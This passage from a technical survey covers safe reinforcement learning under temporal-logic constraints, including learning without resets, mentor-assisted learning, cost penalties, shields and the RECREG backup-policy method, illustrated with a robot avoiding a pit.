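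How much the regret bound limits failures depends on the best policy. Suppose the robot has to cross the passage to reach a goal, and every attempt has a 10% chance of ending in the pit. An agent that already knows the best policy has no regret, but if it keeps trying until it succeeds, it falls 0.11 times per episode on average, or about 1,100 times in 10,000 episodes. If some route is completely safe, p\* is 1 and the regret equals the expected number of violations from running each episode's policy once. The bound then limits violations, although their number may keep growing forever at a slowing rate.

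The limit is also very loose. No episode can add more than 1 to the regret, so R(K) ≤ K holds for any algorithm. For a test grid with 17 states and 4 actions, the new bound improves on this only after more than 20 million episodes. The algorithm did far better than the bound, and its average regret dropped sharply within the first few episodes. It also converged much faster than ω-PAC on a smaller grid. Majumdar and colleagues think this is because the algorithm uses partial evidence straight away, while ω-PAC waits until it has tried an action k times.

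The regret bound leaves out a dangerous part of the learning. To find the graph, the agent runs a separate algorithm that looks for a way to reach every state and then tries every action in each state many times. The pit is one of these states, so the robot deliberately enters it before the first episode that counts toward the regret. The experiments skipped this phase by assuming that the agent already knew the graph.

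Both algorithms depend on resets to return the robot to its starting point after it falls into a pit with no exit. Without resets, the robot running ω-PAC would be stuck after the first of its 29 million falls.

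## Learning in a single life without resets

Whether a robot can learn by trial and error without resets depends mainly on the building. In a communicating building, the robot can get from any state to any other, so no mistake traps it permanently. Kazemi and colleagues show how an agent can learn there from one uninterrupted run, provided that its constraint is absolutely live, meaning that any run that satisfies the constraint would still satisfy it if other events had come first.

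### Resetting the automaton but not the world

The method bases the agent's rewards on an automaton for the constraint. For FG safe, this can be the nondeterministic automaton with the states "waiting" and "committed". The agent chooses when to commit as part of its action, and every safe step after that is an accepting transition. If the agent commits and then falls, the automaton can no longer accept, although the agent can climb out and still satisfy FG safe. The product MDP is therefore not communicating, even though the building's MDP is, and the guarantees of average-reward learning algorithms no longer apply.

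Kazemi and his co-authors therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the robot where it is. The rewards are:

- 1 for an accepting transition
- a negative number c for resetting the automaton
- 0 for anything else

The extra action makes the product communicating again. From any combination of building state and memory state, the robot can walk to the building's initial state, reset the automaton and then take any route that was open to it at the start.

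(The automaton has to be "good for MDPs". This means that an agent that chooses the automaton's moves as it goes along can achieve the highest satisfaction probability that the formula allows. Every LTL formula has such an automaton.)

The agent maximises its average reward per step. Discounted rewards would require a discount factor close to 1, but how close depends on the unknown environment, and many algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches 1. Differential Q-learning, the algorithm in the experiments, avoids discounting. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for each state and action of the product, and an estimate r̄ of the best possible average reward. After action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, it computes

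δ = r − r̄ + max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α is a step size that shrinks over time and η is a positive constant. The algorithm never estimates the transition probabilities.

The penalty c has to be large enough to deter repeated violations. Suppose the constraint is FG safe ∧ GF goal. A safe route takes the robot to the goal once every 20 steps, for an average reward of 0.05. A shortcut gets it there once every 5 steps but leads through the pit, so the robot has to reset the automaton every round. If the 5 steps include the reset and c = −0.5, the shortcut yields (1 − 0.5)/5 = 0.1 per step, so the agent would prefer it even though it violates the constraint. With c = −1, the shortcut yields 0 per step, so the agent would prefer the safe route.

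In general, consider all policies that keep resetting forever and depend only on the current product state, and let p_min be a lower bound on the share of their steps that are resets. If c is below −1/p_min, all these policies have a negative average reward. A policy that never resets earns at least 0, so the best policy eventually stops resetting. The designer can't calculate p_min for an unknown building, so they have to guess c. In the experiments, a c of −1 was enough for eight of the ten tasks, but one needed −2 and another −150.

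No fixed penalty can guarantee that an agent with unlimited memory satisfies FG safe. The agent could stay safe for one step, fall and reset, then stay safe for two steps, fall and reset, and so on. It would violate FG safe, yet its average reward would tend to 1, the same as for staying safe forever. The convergence theorem therefore concerns policies that depend only on the current product state.

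### Why the constraint has to be absolutely live

Once the agent has stopped resetting, the automaton accepts the rest of the trace from its initial state, so the rest of the trace satisfies the formula. If the formula is absolutely live, it still holds after adding the earlier steps back in front, so the whole trace satisfies it too.

For G safe, this last step fails. A robot could fall, climb out, reset the automaton and stay home, earning 1 per step from then on, although the fall has already violated G safe. In effect, resetting the automaton replaces φ with Fφ, so a robot given G safe would learn FG safe. Something similar happens with safe ∨ F goal, which has no bad prefixes. A robot that starts in the pit could climb home and reset the automaton, and that safe step would then count as the first step of the trace.

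If the building is only weakly communicating, absolute liveness isn't enough. Suppose the robot arrives through a delivery chute with two branches that both end in the home room, and only one passes the goal. The robot can never return to the chute, so if it takes the wrong branch, it can't satisfy F goal in its single life. Kazemi and colleagues therefore require a fairness property in this case, because deleting a finite prefix doesn't affect whether a trace satisfies it. For example, GF home is equally achievable whichever branch the robot took. They describe weakly communicating MDPs as the most general class in which any existing algorithm can guarantee to find the best average reward from a single stream of experience.

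### The learned policy and the life that produced it

The convergence theorem covers only the policy the agent eventually learns. It requires the agent to update every state-action pair infinitely often, so the robot must keep trying every action, including the one that takes it into the pit. Its actual life then satisfies GF safe, because it keeps returning to safe states, but violates FG safe, because it keeps falling into the pit. To satisfy FG safe, it would have to stop exploring at some point, and the theorem gives no time by which the policy is good enough.

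Kazemi and his co-authors compared their method with two earlier ones that use discounted rewards, a 2019 method by Hahn, Perez and colleagues and a 2020 method by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues. For each method and task, they sampled 200 combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps without resets. On many tasks, no combination for the earlier methods produced a policy with any chance of satisfying the constraint. On every task, at least one combination for the new method produced a policy that satisfied the constraint with probability 1, though other combinations did worse.

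They then tuned all three methods by hand and allowed the two earlier ones to use resets. The new method, still without resets, was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and the slowest on three others, including the two largest. The tasks were small, with 4 to 2,592 environment states, and no training run took longer than about 20 seconds.

A variant of the method adds a second goal, such as collecting ore in the pit while satisfying GF safe. In normal mode, the robot earns the reward for ore. At each step it has a small probability β of switching to a second mode, where every step earns less than the worst step in normal mode. It returns to normal mode after an accepting transition, which here is a safe step. With a small β, the robot leaves the pit occasionally and loses little ore. For any ε, there is a β that brings the average reward within ε of the best, and reducing β towards zero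 over time reaches the best value exactly. On all seven test tasks, the learned policies satisfied the constraint with probability 1. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the best possible on six tasks and 0.1 below it on the other.

The translation from the previous section, which turns any LTL formula into an average reward, covers far more constraints but relies on resets. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) also points out that the translation was published without an implementation.

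### Learning with a map

An agent that knows which transitions are possible can handle constraints that aren't absolutely live. In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) assume that the agent knows this and a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, but not the exact probabilities or the rewards. They express the constraint as a parity objective, which gives each state a number called its priority. A run satisfies the objective if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

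| Constraint | Priorities |
|---|---|
| GF safe | safe states 0, failures 1 |
| FG safe | failures 1, safe states 2 |
| GF goal ∨ FG home | goal 0, home 2, everywhere else 1 |

With a suitable automaton, every LTL formula becomes a parity objective in the product MDP.

Before it moves, the agent uses the map to rule out states from which it can't be sure of satisfying the constraint. The remaining states may contain several end components. Křetínský and his co-authors first consider a single end component, where the agent can reach every state from every other, and prove two guarantees. Both ensure that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the average reward is within ε of the best value compatible with the constraint. The guarantees differ in how strongly they ensure that the agent satisfies the constraint.

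With finite memory, the agent can satisfy the constraint almost surely (with probability 1). It first takes random actions for a fixed number of steps to estimate the probabilities and rewards. It then goes to the part of the environment with the highest estimated reward among those where it can satisfy the constraint. There it alternates forever between following the best policy it has found for a long stretch and taking random actions for a short one. The random actions ensure that, with probability 1, it keeps visiting every state in that part, including the one with the lowest priority, which is even. The initial exploration can be very long because the bound on its length grows exponentially with the number of states.

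With infinite memory, the agent can satisfy the constraint surely, which means on every possible run, including those with probability zero. Take GF goal ∨ FG home, and suppose that each attempt to reach the goal succeeds with probability one half and that the goal pays more than the home room. A robot that keeps trying satisfies the constraint almost surely, but there is a run on which every attempt fails. To exclude it, the robot can go home for good after 10 failures in a row. A fixed limit costs it the reward, because over an endless life it will reach the limit with probability 1. If it instead raises the limit by one after each success, to 11, 12 and so on, the probability that it ever gives up is at most

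1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/2⁹ ≈ 0.002.

The rising limit is what requires infinite memory.

FG safe also has a drawback that GF safe doesn't. Suppose two workshops give different rewards, and the only route between them leads through the pit. Under GF safe, the robot can keep comparing them forever, and with infinite memory it reaches the best average reward with probability 1. FG safe allows only finitely many trips through the pit, so the robot must eventually settle in one workshop, and unlucky samples may lead it to choose the worse one. Křetínský and colleagues prove with an example of this kind that no strategy can remove that risk, however much memory it uses.

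If the environment has several end components, the guarantee covers only the one in which the agent ends up. The agent may choose the wrong one, and the researchers leave open how it should choose.

### Heaven or Hell

Any learner can get that choice wrong if it has no map. A robot stands in front of two doors it has never tried. One leads to a workshop where it earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other drops it into a pit with no exit, where it earns nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

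If the robot picks the left door with probability p, its expected loss over T steps is (1 − p)T when the workshop is on the left and pT when it is on the right. These add up to T, so the expected loss is at least T/2 in at least one of the buildings. The two-button robot in the previous section could fail because its presses almost never had any effect. Here, a robot with resets would know the correct door after one attempt.

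A robot can rely on staying put only if it knows that staying put is harmless. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which one action keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 per step, and the other traps it forever in a state with no reward. Swapping the actions gives a second environment, and every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two.

Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut and his co-authors sort the existing ones into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help.

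Resets and communicating environments both make errors recoverable. A less obvious way to do this is to measure the agent only against the best it could still do from its current state. By this standard, a robot stuck in a pit with no exit performs perfectly, because no other action would do better. Kosoy observes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

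Prior knowledge can be a list of the dangerous actions, a policy the designer knows to be safe, or a map. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses only a map. Its method divides the environment into regions within which the agent can move freely, and treats the choice of where to settle as a separate problem. But a map that shows two rooms behind one-way doors doesn't show how much reward each room gives, and a robot with a single life can't try both to compare them.

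Liaw and Plaut assume less, giving their agent only the option to abstain and a policy that works in familiar situations. The agent acts only within a trusted region around those situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where acting has proved harmful. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss per round tends to zero. However, the agent's actions don't affect which situations it faces later, so they can't lead it into a trap.

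### Asking a mentor

The remaining option is to ask a mentor for help. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask at any step, and the mentor shows the action they would take in the current state. There are no resets, some states may be impossible to leave, and the number of states may be infinite. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. The agent has to keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear in T, so that regret per step and questions per step both tend to zero as T grows.

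The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions. At each step, it predicts an action and checks whether the mentor has shown it that action in a state within distance ε of the current one. If so, it takes the predicted action; otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also asks at random steps to improve its predictions.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- If two states are close, the mentor's action in one works almost as well in the other. More exactly, copying it changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance, for some constant L.
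- The agent can measure these distances perfectly and observes the state fully.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard it is to learn from examples. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker requirement, is enough if the next state is always sufficiently random.

For states described by n numbers, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

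| n | Growth | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | T at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The result is therefore mainly a proof that such learning is possible. Plaut and his co-authors say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because recognising unfamiliar situations is an open problem. They build on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which aimed only to avoid irreparable harm. The new proof shows that an agent that can avoid such harm in every environment of the model also earns nearly as much as its mentor.

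Kosoy's earlier result needs far fewer questions but assumes much more about the environment. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must start with a finite list of hypotheses about the transition probabilities and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and must always have at least some small probability of taking an optimal one.

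At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor act and watches.

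With a discount factor γ, the agent effectively plans over H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Its regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of times it hands over control grows as H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, that is about 32 handovers, multiplied by a constant that grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. Kosoy's agent can also outperform an advisor who mostly chooses at random among the safe actions, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent comes close to its mentor's performance.

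### Which constraints a mentor makes workable

Both results concern rewards, so applying them to LTL requires the product MDP. The mentor and the agent must then observe the memory state as well as the state of the building. For example, if the robot must not enter the lab after touching the chemical, a clean robot at the lab door must be treated as far from a contaminated one in the same place, or the agent will copy the mentor's action from the wrong state.

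Help is most valuable for safety properties such as G safe and bounded recovery, which a learner can't explore by making the mistake once. In their proof, Plaut and colleagues bound the difference between the agent's and the mentor's state probabilities, and this bound tends to zero as T grows. In the product, "violated" is one of these states, so the agent's probability of violating the constraint within T steps is at most slightly higher than the mentor's. The bound applies to the planned lifetime of T steps, not the infinite trace, so the guarantee for G safe covers only the first T steps.

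With Kosoy's method, the designer can give a reward of 1 per step until the violation and 0 afterwards. A fall then becomes a trap in the product even if the pit has a ramp, so an advisor who meets the assumptions never demonstrates an avoidable fall to the agent.

The robot needs less help to satisfy FG safe or GF safe, because it can learn about pits with a ramp by itself and needs the mentor only for pits without an exit. We cannot tell from a finite lifetime whether the trace satisfies either formula, but a mentor can keep the robot in the part of the building where it can still satisfy them.

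The choice of reward can change whether an advisor counts as safe. Suppose the robot can choose between two wings of a building. In the east wing it will be safe only at every tenth step, forever. On the way to the west wing it has a 0.5 probability of falling into a pit with no exit, but if it gets through, it will be safe at every step. The robot satisfies GF safe with probability 1 if it goes east and 0.5 if it goes west. A reward of 1 per safe step gives the opposite ranking, with an average of 0.1 in the east and 0.5 in the west. Under that reward, Kosoy's definition would classify an advisor who went east as unsafe. The agent of Plaut and colleagues never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions, so it would follow a mentor who went east. This problem doesn't arise for Kazemi's method, because in a communicating building the highest satisfaction probability of an absolutely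 live formula is 0 or 1.

A mentor can also warn the robot about the smooth slope above the pit, where the label is still "safe" but a fall is already certain. The robot can learn where the slope begins by watching the mentor turn back, without sliding down it. But the robot has to recognise that the floor ahead is unfamiliar and ask the mentor before stepping onto it.

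## Enforcing a constraint during learning: penalties, shields and backup policies

A mentor can stop a robot before it steps onto the smooth slope, but most learning agents have no mentor. Their designers can instead penalize violations or add a component that overrides dangerous actions. Penalties require no knowledge of the environment, but the agent has to commit violations to learn about them. An override can prevent even the first violation if someone knows enough about the environment beforehand.

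### Turning violations into costs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add LTL rules to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their method, PPO-LTL, translates each rule into an automaton that runs alongside the environment. When the automaton makes a transition that signals a violation, the agent incurs a cost, and more serious rules carry larger costs. The agent then has to maximise its expected reward J_R while keeping its expected cost J_C within a budget d. To do this, the algorithm maximises

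J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ acts as a price per unit of cost. After each round of training it measures the average cost Ĵ_C and adjusts the price with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d)).

The price rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls when the agent stays within it.

In a driving simulator, plain PPO had a collision rate of 0.262, and a strict version of PPO-LTL reduced it to 0.143. A version of PPO-LTL with a larger budget completed 24% of its route on average, compared with 1% for plain PPO. But each average comes from three training runs, and the collision rates varied by about 0.11 in either direction. Although its collision rate was lower, the strict version had a much higher collision count than plain PPO, 154 compared with 8. In a second environment, where a robot moves between coloured zones, the two versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, and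 plain PPO at 3.7%. The evidence that PPO-LTL makes an agent safer is therefore mixed.

### What an expected cost leaves out

A budget on expected cost allows the agent to trade one kind of failure for another. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 10 to falling into a pit with no exit and a cost of 1 to scraping a wall. A robot with a 1% chance of falling has an expected cost of 0.1 per run, and so does a robot that never falls but scrapes a wall once in every ten runs. Raising the cost of a fall to 1,000 makes it count as much as 1,000 scrapes instead of 10, but the agent can still trade one for the other.

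The problem remains even if there is only one kind of failure. Suppose each fall costs 1. One robot falls once in every run, and another falls ten times in one run out of ten and never in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run, but the first satisfies G safe with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.9.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, argue that a strict safety constraint depends only on whether a run ever becomes unsafe, so learning the sum of future costs is harder and slower than necessary. Their algorithm uses a safety value that is positive at safe steps and negative at unsafe ones. For each action, the agent predicts the lowest safety value in the rest of the run. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted lowest value is above zero.

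To test this idea, the researchers trained the same algorithm with summed costs, using the best of four budgets. They used three simulated robots and tasks that combined goals with safety constraints. Agents that predicted the minimum completed the tasks without a violation in 75.4% of trials, compared with 4.6% for agents that predicted the sum.

The new constraint still averages over runs, because it requires the *expected* minimum to be above zero. If a policy's minimum is 1 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth, the average is 0.8, so the policy would pass despite the violation in the tenth run. This can't happen if the policy always produces the same run from a given starting point.

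### Why a late violation looks cheap

Another problem is that discounting makes later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation with a cost of 1 counts as 0.90 if it happens at step 10, but only 0.0066 at step 500. A robot that minimises discounted cost would therefore choose a certain fall at step 500 over a 1% chance of falling at step 1, which has an expected discounted cost of 0.0099.

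Eventual discounting removes this preference by starting to discount only when the violation happens. The automaton for a safety property never leaves its violated state, so the agent then incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. Every violating trace has the same total cost,

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

whether the violation came at step 10 or step 500. Traces without a violation cost nothing. The expected cost is therefore the probability of violation multiplied by a constant, and minimising one minimises the other. Goodall and Belardinelli use this method in RECREG to train a policy whose only purpose is to avoid violations.

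### Shields that rule out every violation

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that are too dangerous. The shields for hardware controllers described in an earlier section corrected outputs that broke a rule. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where the shield must also account for how the environment responds.

A classical shield works in the product MDP, which combines the environment with the automaton for the constraint. Before the agent starts, an algorithm computes the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever:

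1. Start with every product state in which the constraint is not yet violated.
2. Remove each state where every action has some chance of leading outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out.

The shield then allows an action only if all its possible next states are in the remaining set.

In the building with a home room, a passage and a pit, the constraint G safe excludes the pit from the set at the start. The algorithm then removes the passage, because walking on from there can end in the pit. It keeps the home room, because the robot can wait there. The shield therefore lets the robot wait at home but not enter the passage. For the same reason, it would keep the robot off the smooth slope, even though the slope is labelled "safe".

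Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that if the designer tolerates no risk, an agent that uses this shield and starts inside the set never violates the constraint, whatever it proposes. In that case, the shield also never interferes with a policy that was already free of risk.

The algorithm needs a model that includes every possible transition, but not their probabilities. If the designer leaves out the trapdoor, the shield will let the robot walk onto it. The model can also omit details that don't affect safety, such as where the rewards are.

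A classical shield also treats a one-in-a-million risk of violation the same as a certain violation. When Heck and colleagues tested one in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, it allowed only 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking agent proposed.

### No perfect shield for a tolerated risk

Designers who accept some risk need a shield that limits the total probability of violation. Checking each action separately isn't enough. A shield that allowed any action with at most a 10% chance of a fall would let the robot cross the passage repeatedly, and the probability of at least one fall in ten crossings would be 0.65.

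Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep every agent within the limit on the probability of violation and leave every safe policy unchanged. In a robot version of their five-state example, a lift takes the robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. On each floor, the robot can take the stairs, which are harmless, or jump into a pit that contains ore. The designer accepts a violation probability of at most 0.5.

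| Policy | Probability of violation | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the stairs | 0 | yes |
| Jump only on the first floor | 0.5 | yes |
| Jump only on the second floor | 0.5 | yes |
| Jump on both floors | 1 | no |

Suppose the robot arrives on the first floor and is about to jump. If the shield blocks the jump, it interferes with the policy that jumps only on the first floor, even though that policy is within the limit. If the shield allows the jump, it must block jumps on the second floor, which interferes with the policy that jumps only there. The shield can't determine which policy the robot is following, because that depends on what the robot would have done on the other floor. Similar examples exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

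A designer therefore has to give up either the guarantee or some of the jumps. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have made the safest choice on the other floor. It allows both jumps, so it can't guarantee the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choice on the other floor and blocks both jumps. A saturated shield, their third kind, allows as much as possible without exceeding the limit. In this example, it could allow jumps on one floor only, or let the robot jump with probability p on the first floor and 1 − p on the second.

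The researchers approach a saturated shield in practice by starting with a strict one and going through a list of actions the agent has proposed. They permit each action if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters, because permitting jumps on the first floor uses up the whole allowance. The list can come from old log files or the agent's previous episodes. The shield must not change during an episode. Otherwise it could approve a jump on whichever floor the robot reached, and the robot would end up in the pit every time.

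In one of their tests, a simulated drone delivers packages near obstacles and other drones, with a limit of 0.2:

| Shield | Share of actions allowed | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.240 |
| Classical | 21% | 0 |
| Separate limit on each action | 100% | 0.240 |
| Built from earlier episodes | 54% | 0.160 |
| Built from log files | 66% | 0.200 |

The shields built from experience allowed two to three times as many actions as the classical one and stayed within the limit. For a drone that chose its actions at random, however, they allowed no more actions than the classical shield did. All of these shields require the exact transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have.

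### A violation budget that the agent divides

The robot in the lift could avoid the problem by announcing its plan before the lift moves. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) use this idea in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield, ProbShield, gives the agent a violation budget, which is the probability of violation that it may still incur from its current state. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every possible next state. If its current budget is y, the new budgets v(s′) must satisfy

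Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y, summed over s′.

The budget at each state must be at least an upper bound on the smallest violation probability achievable from that state. Otherwise, the agent could reach a state where no action is permitted.

In the lift, the robot has a budget of 0.5. It can assign a budget of 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. It may then jump if it reaches the first floor, but must take the stairs if it reaches the second. It could also reverse the two budgets. Heck's impossibility result doesn't apply here, because it concerns shields that use only the past and the current choice of action and don't divide the budget in advance.

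ProbShield needs to know the transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each probability with an interval estimated from data, and require the budgets to satisfy the inequality for the worst probabilities in those intervals. Suppose the data show only that the lift goes to the first floor with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot can no longer assign that floor a budget of 1, because the worst case would be 0.6, which exceeds 0.5. It can assign at most 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so it may jump there with probability 0.83. Better data make the shield less restrictive without making it less safe. If the interval narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51, for example, the limit rises to 0.98.

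Every policy the shield allows provably meets the safety threshold, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. The best policy under the shield also provably approaches the best safe policy as the intervals shrink. As with the trapdoor in an earlier section, the designer must also supply either the transition graph or a minimum transition probability.

In tests on three small environments, each in two variants, the robust shields met their safety thresholds. Shields that used simple estimates of the probabilities often missed them when they had few samples, although they earned high rewards. With very little data, the intervals in one environment were so wide that no robust shield existed. The researchers measured safety in only 15 episodes per run, too few to detect rare violations, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

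The data come from a simulator, not from the shielded agent. Before that agent starts, the researchers try every action in every simulated state, up to 20,000 times each. The simulated robot can fall into the pit repeatedly during this phase, and the shield then protects the real robot.

### RECREG: judging an action by what the backup can still do

RECREG can also work without a simulator or known probabilities, though with weaker guarantees. It trains two policies at once. The task policy tries to earn reward, and the backup policy tries only to avoid violations, using the cost with eventual discounting. At step t the agent proceeds as follows:

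1. The task policy proposes an action a.
2. The shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes a now and follows the backup policy from then on.
3. If this probability is below the risk budget for the step, ε_t, the agent takes a. Otherwise it takes the action that the backup policy recommends.
4. The agent updates both policies with the result. If the shield rejected a, the task policy also records a value of zero for it.

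RECREG treats the actions that pass the check in the third step as the recoverable set. "Recoverable" has a different meaning here than in earlier sections. RECREG handles safety properties, which an agent can never satisfy after a violation, so the backup policy has to return the agent to a safer situation before a violation happens.

An earlier method, Recovery RL, evaluates an action by what the task policy and backup together would do next. A state can then look dangerous simply because the task policy tends to take unsafe actions there. RECREG instead evaluates an action by whether the backup could still keep the agent safe, so the shield can allow more actions as the backup improves.

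Recording a value of zero for rejected actions also teaches the task policy to propose other actions, because rewards in RECREG are never negative and zero is therefore the lowest possible value. Otherwise, the policy might keep proposing a dangerous action that the shield had let through early in training and that still has a high estimated value.

### Dividing the risk between steps

The budgets ε_t must add up to no more than the total tolerated risk ε. To see why this limits the probability of violation, suppose the backup policy carries no risk at the start, like waiting at home. Any violation must then follow a last action that the shield approved. If that action was at step t, the agent followed the backup policy from then on, so the probability of such a violation is below ε_t. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives at most ε. The argument works for any task policy.

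The designer can divide ε equally over a fixed number of steps, or use a series that covers an infinite lifetime:

ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²).

Both ways of dividing the risk can be very cautious. Suppose crossing a safer passage takes one step and has a 0.1% chance of a fall, and ε = 0.05. The robot could cross 51 times before its total risk exceeded 5%. If it divides the risk equally over 100 steps, each step has a budget of 0.05%, so the robot is never allowed to cross. With the infinite series, the first step has a budget of 3%, but the budget falls below 0.1% after five steps.

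Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also use a running budget. After each step, they subtract only the risk that the step itself caused a violation, then adjust the rest for the fact that the agent survived. After one crossing, the robot has

(0.05 − 0.001) / 0.999 ≈ 0.04905

left. In this example, the method allows all 51 crossings.

RECREG can still block policies that are within the total limit. In the lift example, a jump is certain to cause a violation, so it exceeds every step's budget and RECREG blocks it on both floors. RECREG's proof of optimality compares the task policy only with policies that stay within the same per-step limits.

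### Three levels of prior knowledge

The remaining difficulty is estimating the probability of violation in the second step of the procedure. RECREG has three ways to do this.

In exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, so only the rewards are unknown. An algorithm computes the safest backup policy and the recoverable set before training.

In model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from how often each transition has occurred, then looks a fixed number of steps H ahead. The guarantee begins only when the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

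(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where ε′ is an allowance for error smaller than the budget for a step and δ is a tolerated probability that the check is wrong. For a building with three states and two actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6 billion, leaving out a constant factor. The count includes actions in the pit, so a robot without resets could never complete it if the pit had no exit.

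In model-free mode, the agent directly learns each action's probability of leading to a violation within H steps, without estimating transition probabilities. The guarantee holds only once the learned violation probabilities have converged.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared exact mode with ProbShield, which has the same information:

| Environment | Required safety probability | RECREG: return, safety | ProbShield: return, safety |
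|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00, 1.000 | 0.93, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

RECREG earned higher returns than ProbShield in all four environments. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported margin of error. In theory, ProbShield should earn at least as much as RECREG, because it permits more policies. The researchers attribute its lower returns to the many ways of dividing a budget, which make a good policy harder to find.

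The two learning modes also met the required safety probability in most environments, but missed it in some of the larger ones. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out any violations the agents committed earlier.

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a system that learns a neural-network model of its environment and trains on futures predicted by that model. One test in the submarine game Seaquest used a deadline similar to those for bounded recovery, requiring the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and had a low violation rate. Any guarantee here depends on the learned model's accuracy.

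### A backup controller supplied in advance

RECREG's backup policy is unreliable at first in the two learning modes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the designer already has a simple backup controller. The designer must also know a region of safe states that the system never leaves while this controller is running. For the robot in the building, the controller could be "go home and wait" and the region the home room.

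The agent uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with each prediction, to learn how the rest of the environment behaves. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup controller then took over for N steps. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state to represent the uncertainty. The shield approves the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one also lies within the known region. Where the agent has little data, the ellipsoids are large, so the shield tends to keep the agent near states where it has more data.

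In tests of this version on ten control tasks, such as balancing a pole and steering around obstacles, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on every task at the end of training. A version of PPO that used only a penalty had a safety probability of zero on four of them. But early in training the shielded agent also committed some violations, because the models' uncertainty estimates were still poor.

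On the most complex task, the result depended entirely on the backup controller. A simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The known region was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and received the full reward for doing so.

The methods differ in what the designer has to supply and in when their guarantees begin:

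| Method | What the designer supplies | When the safety guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-LTL | Costs and a budget | Never |
| Classical shield | Every possible transition | At the first step |
| ProbShield | Exact transition probabilities | At the first step |
| Robust shield | Simulator data, and a transition graph or minimum probability | At the agent's first step, with a chosen confidence |
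| RECREG, exact | Exact transition probabilities | At the first step |
| RECREG, model-based | How far to look ahead | After enough visits to every state and action |
| RECREG, model-free | How far to look ahead | Once the estimates have converged |
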